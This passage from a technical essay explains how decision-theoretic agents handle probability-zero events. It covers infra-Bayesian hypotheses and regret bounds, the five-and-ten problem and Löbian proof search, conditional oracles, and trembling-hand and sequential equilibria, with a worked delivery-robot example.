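Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, starts from that admission. Its hypotheses don't have to describe everything. In the simplest version, a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations (one that contains every mixture of its members). The environment may use any distribution in the set and may switch at every step, even in response to the agent's past actions. The agent judges each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in that action's set.

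In Kosoy's bit example, a hypothesis can state that each even bit has a 60% chance of being a one, independently of all earlier bits, and leave the odd bits completely open. If the agent earns a point for each even bit it guesses correctly, then under this hypothesis it is guaranteed an average of 0.6 points per guess by always guessing one, whatever the odd bits are. Averaging over the possible odd bits would turn the set of distributions back into a single distribution, which might again exclude the truth.

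The guarantee concerns rewards, whereas the merging theorem concerns predictions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a hypothesis M true if the environment always stays within M's sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. They define the agent's regret over T rounds as

T × (the best average reward that M guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward),

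for the worst environment in which M is true. For some classes of hypotheses, they prove that regret grows no faster than about √T. The average shortfall per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which hypothesis is true, and it does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, however.

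An agent that uses sets of distributions can still rule out an observation that later occurs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the general update rule. The rule keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation and adds a constant for the reward the agent would have expected if it had observed something else. This constant keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. But if every distribution in the agent's sets gave the observation probability zero, only the constants are left. All plans then look equally good, and rescaling the result means dividing by zero again. A designer can prevent this by using larger sets, but they give a weaker guarantee. A set that contains every distribution guarantees only the worst reward the environment could deliver.

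Aryal and colleagues measured this loss in a game with two levers. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the 70% lever also has some chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents did.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
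| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The table shows the Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and much worse in typical safe worlds. The experiment doesn't test observations that a model had ruled out, because even the misinformed Bayesian gave the risky world a probability of 1%. A catastrophe would have corrected its beliefs, but it pulled the wrong lever before it had that evidence.

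## What if the zero-probability event is the agent's own action?

An agent that can predict its own choice gives probability zero to every option it won't take, but it can't choose well without knowing what each of those options would lead to. The delivery robot with a joint model had this problem at the junction.

Evidential decision theory rates an action a by the expected utility given that the agent takes it:

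E(U given a) = Σ u × P(U = u and a) / P(a), summed over the possible utilities u.

For an action with probability zero, every term is 0/0.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It is a program in a deterministic world and knows its own code. Its world model gives probability 1 to taking the $5, so the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined. If the software replaces undefined values with 0, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The model's prediction comes true, and the agent never sees anything that would correct the 0.

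Replacing undefined values with a large number, such as 100, doesn't work either. An agent certain of taking the $5 would then take the $10, and an agent certain of taking the $10 would take the $5. An agent that gave both bills a positive probability would have correct expectations and would certainly take the $10. So the agent can't predict its own choice accurately. In the comments on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post by the decision theorist Jessica Taylor, a reader suggests a similar rule for agents that reason by proofs: take any action that the model gives probability zero. Taylor replies that such rules can lead to liar paradoxes, since an agent might take an action if and only if that action has probability zero.

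The same failure can occur without probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes an agent that takes the $10 by default but first searches for a proof that the $5 is better. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. If S has a proof, the agent eventually finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" sentence with a false condition as true.
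3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Giving this agent more time to think makes the error more certain, because it needs enough time to find the proof.

*Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (Pruss, 2026) raises the problem for an agent that chooses correctly. A perfectly rational agent that expects more from A than from B has no chance of choosing B. Its expectation conditional on choosing B is then undefined, and so is the comparison that was supposed to justify choosing A. One reply is that real agents always have some chance of choosing badly, but Pruss doubts that they have any chance of choosing a year of torture over a donut. He adds that we need perfect agents for other purposes,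 such as Good's theorem. As usually interpreted, the theorem holds that more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational agent's choice (under some independence conditions), which is false for imperfect agents. Pruss thinks we could probably extend the theorem to a limit of ever more nearly perfect agents, but would prefer not to need a limit.

### Intervening and exploring

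Causal decision theory avoids the division. The agent imagines that something outside it sets the action, while everything the action doesn't cause stays the same. The value of taking the $10 is then 10, whatever the agent expects to do. Taylor objects that in a deterministic world, an agent whose code outputs "$10" could take the $5 only if a physical law failed, and the failure might have other effects.

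An environment model takes the action as an input, so it has this kind of intervention built in. Wyeth and colleagues discuss Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. They note that one way of defining its values makes it "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist".

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when every probability is positive. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) requires every action to have positive probability, so its predictor must err with some probability ε above zero. Under evidential theory, taking one box is worth (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. Under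 causal theory, the contents are fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. As ε shrinks to zero, the evidential values approach $1,000,000 and $1,000, but this doesn't settle which theory is right.

An evidential agent could instead rely on its hardware being imperfect, so that no action has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant show why this isn't enough. Suppose the left road is worth 5 to the delivery robot and the right road 10. The robot turns left except on one trip in a million, when a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it right, with a loss of 100 in value from the damage. Given that it turns right, the robot is certainly damaged, so the expected value is −90. The robot therefore keeps turning left because it correctly associates turning right with damage, even though the right road itself is better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point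 that an agent needs to know an action's effects, but the conditional distribution can instead reflect the action's possible causes.

Deliberate exploration gives the rare action another cause. If the robot also turns right at random on one trip in a thousand, damage explains only about a thousandth of its right turns, and the expected value of turning right rises to about 9.9. The robot mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those trips as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent takes a different action if it is too sure what it will do.

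Exploration is dangerous if the untried road ends at a cliff. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring when others can predict what it will do. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a random, one-off theft but wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal. An agent that learned from its random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable.

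Without exploration, a bad expectation can last indefinitely. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior for Hutter's idealised agent AIXI. With this prior, AIXI sticks to a policy chosen in advance as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero, even though the prior gives every computable world a nonzero probability. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes a similar trap for agents that take their beliefs from a simulated betting market. A rich trader bets that an option would turn out badly if the agent chose it. The agent avoids the option and the market cancels the bets, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet next time.

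### Conditional oracles

A Bayesian agent that conditions on its own actions faces another obstacle, because it has to simulate worlds containing a copy of itself, which is also simulating worlds, and so on forever. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, break this loop with an idealised oracle that some theories of universal prediction also use. In the version in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with probability above a threshold p. The oracle must answer correctly, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. This avoids the liar paradox. If a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program's probability of outputting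 1 exactly 1/2.

An ordinary reflective oracle can still give any answer about what follows from an action with probability zero, so an agent that always takes the $5 and one that always takes the $10 are both consistent. But Taylor noticed that the $5 agent is extremely unstable, because its expectations become correct if it gives the $10 any positive probability. Conditional oracles make use of this instability.

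In Taylor's version, the agent either wins or loses, so let taking the $10 count as winning. A conditional oracle is a complete list of yes-or-no answers to questions about which of two conditions makes an outcome more probable. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5, and takes the $10 if the answer is "yes". The oracle is a random draw from some distribution, and the questions are about a world whose oracle is drawn from that same distribution. Let q be the probability of a "yes", which is also the probability that the agent takes the $10.

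1. To avoid dividing by zero, Taylor multiplies out the comparison. "Yes" is correct if P(win and $10) × P($5) is greater than P(win and $5) × P($10), and "no" if it is smaller. If they are equal, any answer is allowed.
2. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the first product is q(1 − q) and the second is 0, so the correct answer is "yes".
3. If q is 0, both products are 0 and any answer is allowed, including the "no" that keeps the agent taking the $5.
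4. Taylor removes this freedom by taking a limit. She considers distributions that give every possible oracle a positive probability and that approach the original one, and finds the correct answers for each. Only limits of those answers, and mixtures of such limits, are now allowed. As q shrinks towards 0, the correct answer is always "yes", so "yes" is the only answer allowed at 0.
5. The final distribution must answer questions about itself correctly. Every value of q now requires the answer "yes", which means that q must be 1.

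The agent therefore takes the $10 with certainty and never explores, but its comparison with the $5 is still well defined. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable distribution exists for any finite set of programs that always halt.

The limit makes no difference to an action that already has positive probability. If a robot never turns right on purpose but a cosmic ray could make its wheels turn right, then conditioning on its wheels turning right will still lead it to infer that a cosmic ray was the cause.

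### A threat with probability zero

Taylor divides an agent that must choose among three options into two parts. The first part takes the first option or passes control to the second part, which chooses between the other two. A later comment on the post shows how this can fail. Suppose the first option is worth 0, and the others are worth 1/2 and 1. The agent can permanently settle on the option worth 1/2, because the second part expects the first part to take the option worth 0 if the second part would choose the one worth 1.

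We can construct a sequence of distributions that supports this expectation. One oracle supplies the answers for both parts, so their choices can be correlated.

| First part | Second part | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| passes control | picks 1/2 | all the rest |
| takes 0 | picks 1 | e |
| passes control | picks 1 | e² |
| takes 0 | picks 1/2 | e² |

With e = 0.01, the expected payoff is about 0.01 given that the second part picks 1, and about 0.50 given that it picks 1/2. So picking 1/2 is correct at every step and in the limit, where the threat to take 0 has probability zero. If we swap the probabilities in the second and third rows, picking 1 has an expected payoff of about 0.99. But Taylor's definition accepts an outcome if any suitable sequence supports it, so the good sequence doesn't exclude the bad outcome.

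The comment suggests allowing oracles to give more than two answers, but calls this a serious problem for decisions made in sequence and for several agents with a shared goal. The underlying, more general criticism is that the limit ensures an agent has some expectation for every action, but allows agents to behave absurdly with a probability that shrinks to zero. After a rare action, that absurd behaviour may be all the agent has left to expect.

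### Trembling hands

Game theorists met this problem much earlier. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A shop owner's threat to start a ruinous price war can keep a competitor out of town, so the owner never has to decide whether to carry it out. The threat and the competitor's decision to stay away are best replies to each other, even though a rational owner wouldn't start the war if the competitor came.

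Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) excludes such threats by making every move possible. As van Damme describes it in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), each player has a small probability of "momentary insanity" at every decision, and may then make any available move. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these disturbed games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. Every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one such equilibrium. An equilibrium qualifies if it is a limit for just one suitable sequence of mistakes, and Taylor notes the similarity to conditional oracles.

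Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, include the players' beliefs in the definition. Suppose a player reaches a situation h that the equilibrium gave probability zero, and x is one of the histories that could have led there. The player's probability for x must be

limit of Pₖ(x given h) as k grows,

where each Pₖ comes from strategies that give every move a positive probability, and these strategies approach the equilibrium. Each player's strategy must then be optimal given these beliefs. Kreps and Wilson thought that such beliefs would always fit some single conjecture about how the others had played, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that they need not.

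### Ice at the junction

The delivery robot shows how much depends on the mistakes. Suppose the junction is icy on 10% of days, and the robot can't see the ice. Turning left is worth 5. Turning right is worth 10 on a dry day and −10 on an icy one. The robot plans to turn left, but its wheels sometimes slip and send it right. If this happens with probability e on ice and e² on dry ground,

P(ice given right) = 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9e²) = 1 / (1 + 9e).

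This is 0.53 when e is 0.1, 0.92 when e is 0.01 and 0.99 when e is 0.001. In the limit, the robot never turns right, but it is certain that there would be ice if it did. If we swap the two rates, the robot becomes certain that the ground would be dry.

| Slips on ice | Slips on dry ground | P(ice given right) in the limit | Expected value of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | e² | 1 | −10 |
| e | e | 0.1 | 8 |
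| e² | e | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the robot has a reason to keep turning left. In the other two rows it should turn right, so "always left" isn't stable. The probability of ice can also approach any other p strictly between 0 and 1 if we make slips on ice 9p/(1 − p) times as frequent as slips on dry ground.

This is the discrete version of the strip and the wedge around the line of equal temperatures. Every row has the same prior and limiting policy, and the slip rates determine the posterior, as the widths of the two regions did. The powers of e also work like positions in a ranked list of distributions.

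Which row is right depends on the question the robot is answering. If it finds itself sliding to the right, it should use the real slip rates, and if those are positive, the ratio formula needs no limit. If it is deciding whether to turn right, slips are irrelevant, because choosing to turn right doesn't make ice more likely. Causal decision theory gives a value of 8, and so does exploration independent of the weather. An evidential robot gets the same value if it conditions on its program's choice instead of on the movement of its wheels, provided the choice is independent of the ice in the limiting sequence.

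*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) requires mistakes to be much rarer when they lower the player's payoff more. An example from van Damme's survey, with one payoff set to 3, shows the effect. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

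Suppose player 1 intends to play safe and player 2 intends to play B. If player 1 picks "bottom" by mistake with probability e and "top" with probability e², B is player 2's best choice, and player 1 has no reason to change. If we swap the rates, player 2 prefers A, and player 1 then prefers "top". Myerson's rule requires the second pattern, because against B player 1 loses two points by playing "bottom" and only one by playing "top". So the rule excludes this equilibrium.

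The rule is plausible for players who take more care when more is at stake, but not for the robot's wheels, which slip most often on ice, where a slip does the most harm.

When a robot chooses a steering angle instead of a road, even random mistakes can leave every exact angle with probability zero. A designer can approximate the choice with finitely many angles, then take a limit. But Myerson and Reny (2011) warn that a sequence of finite games can seem to converge to the infinite game while the limits of its equilibria seem wrong.
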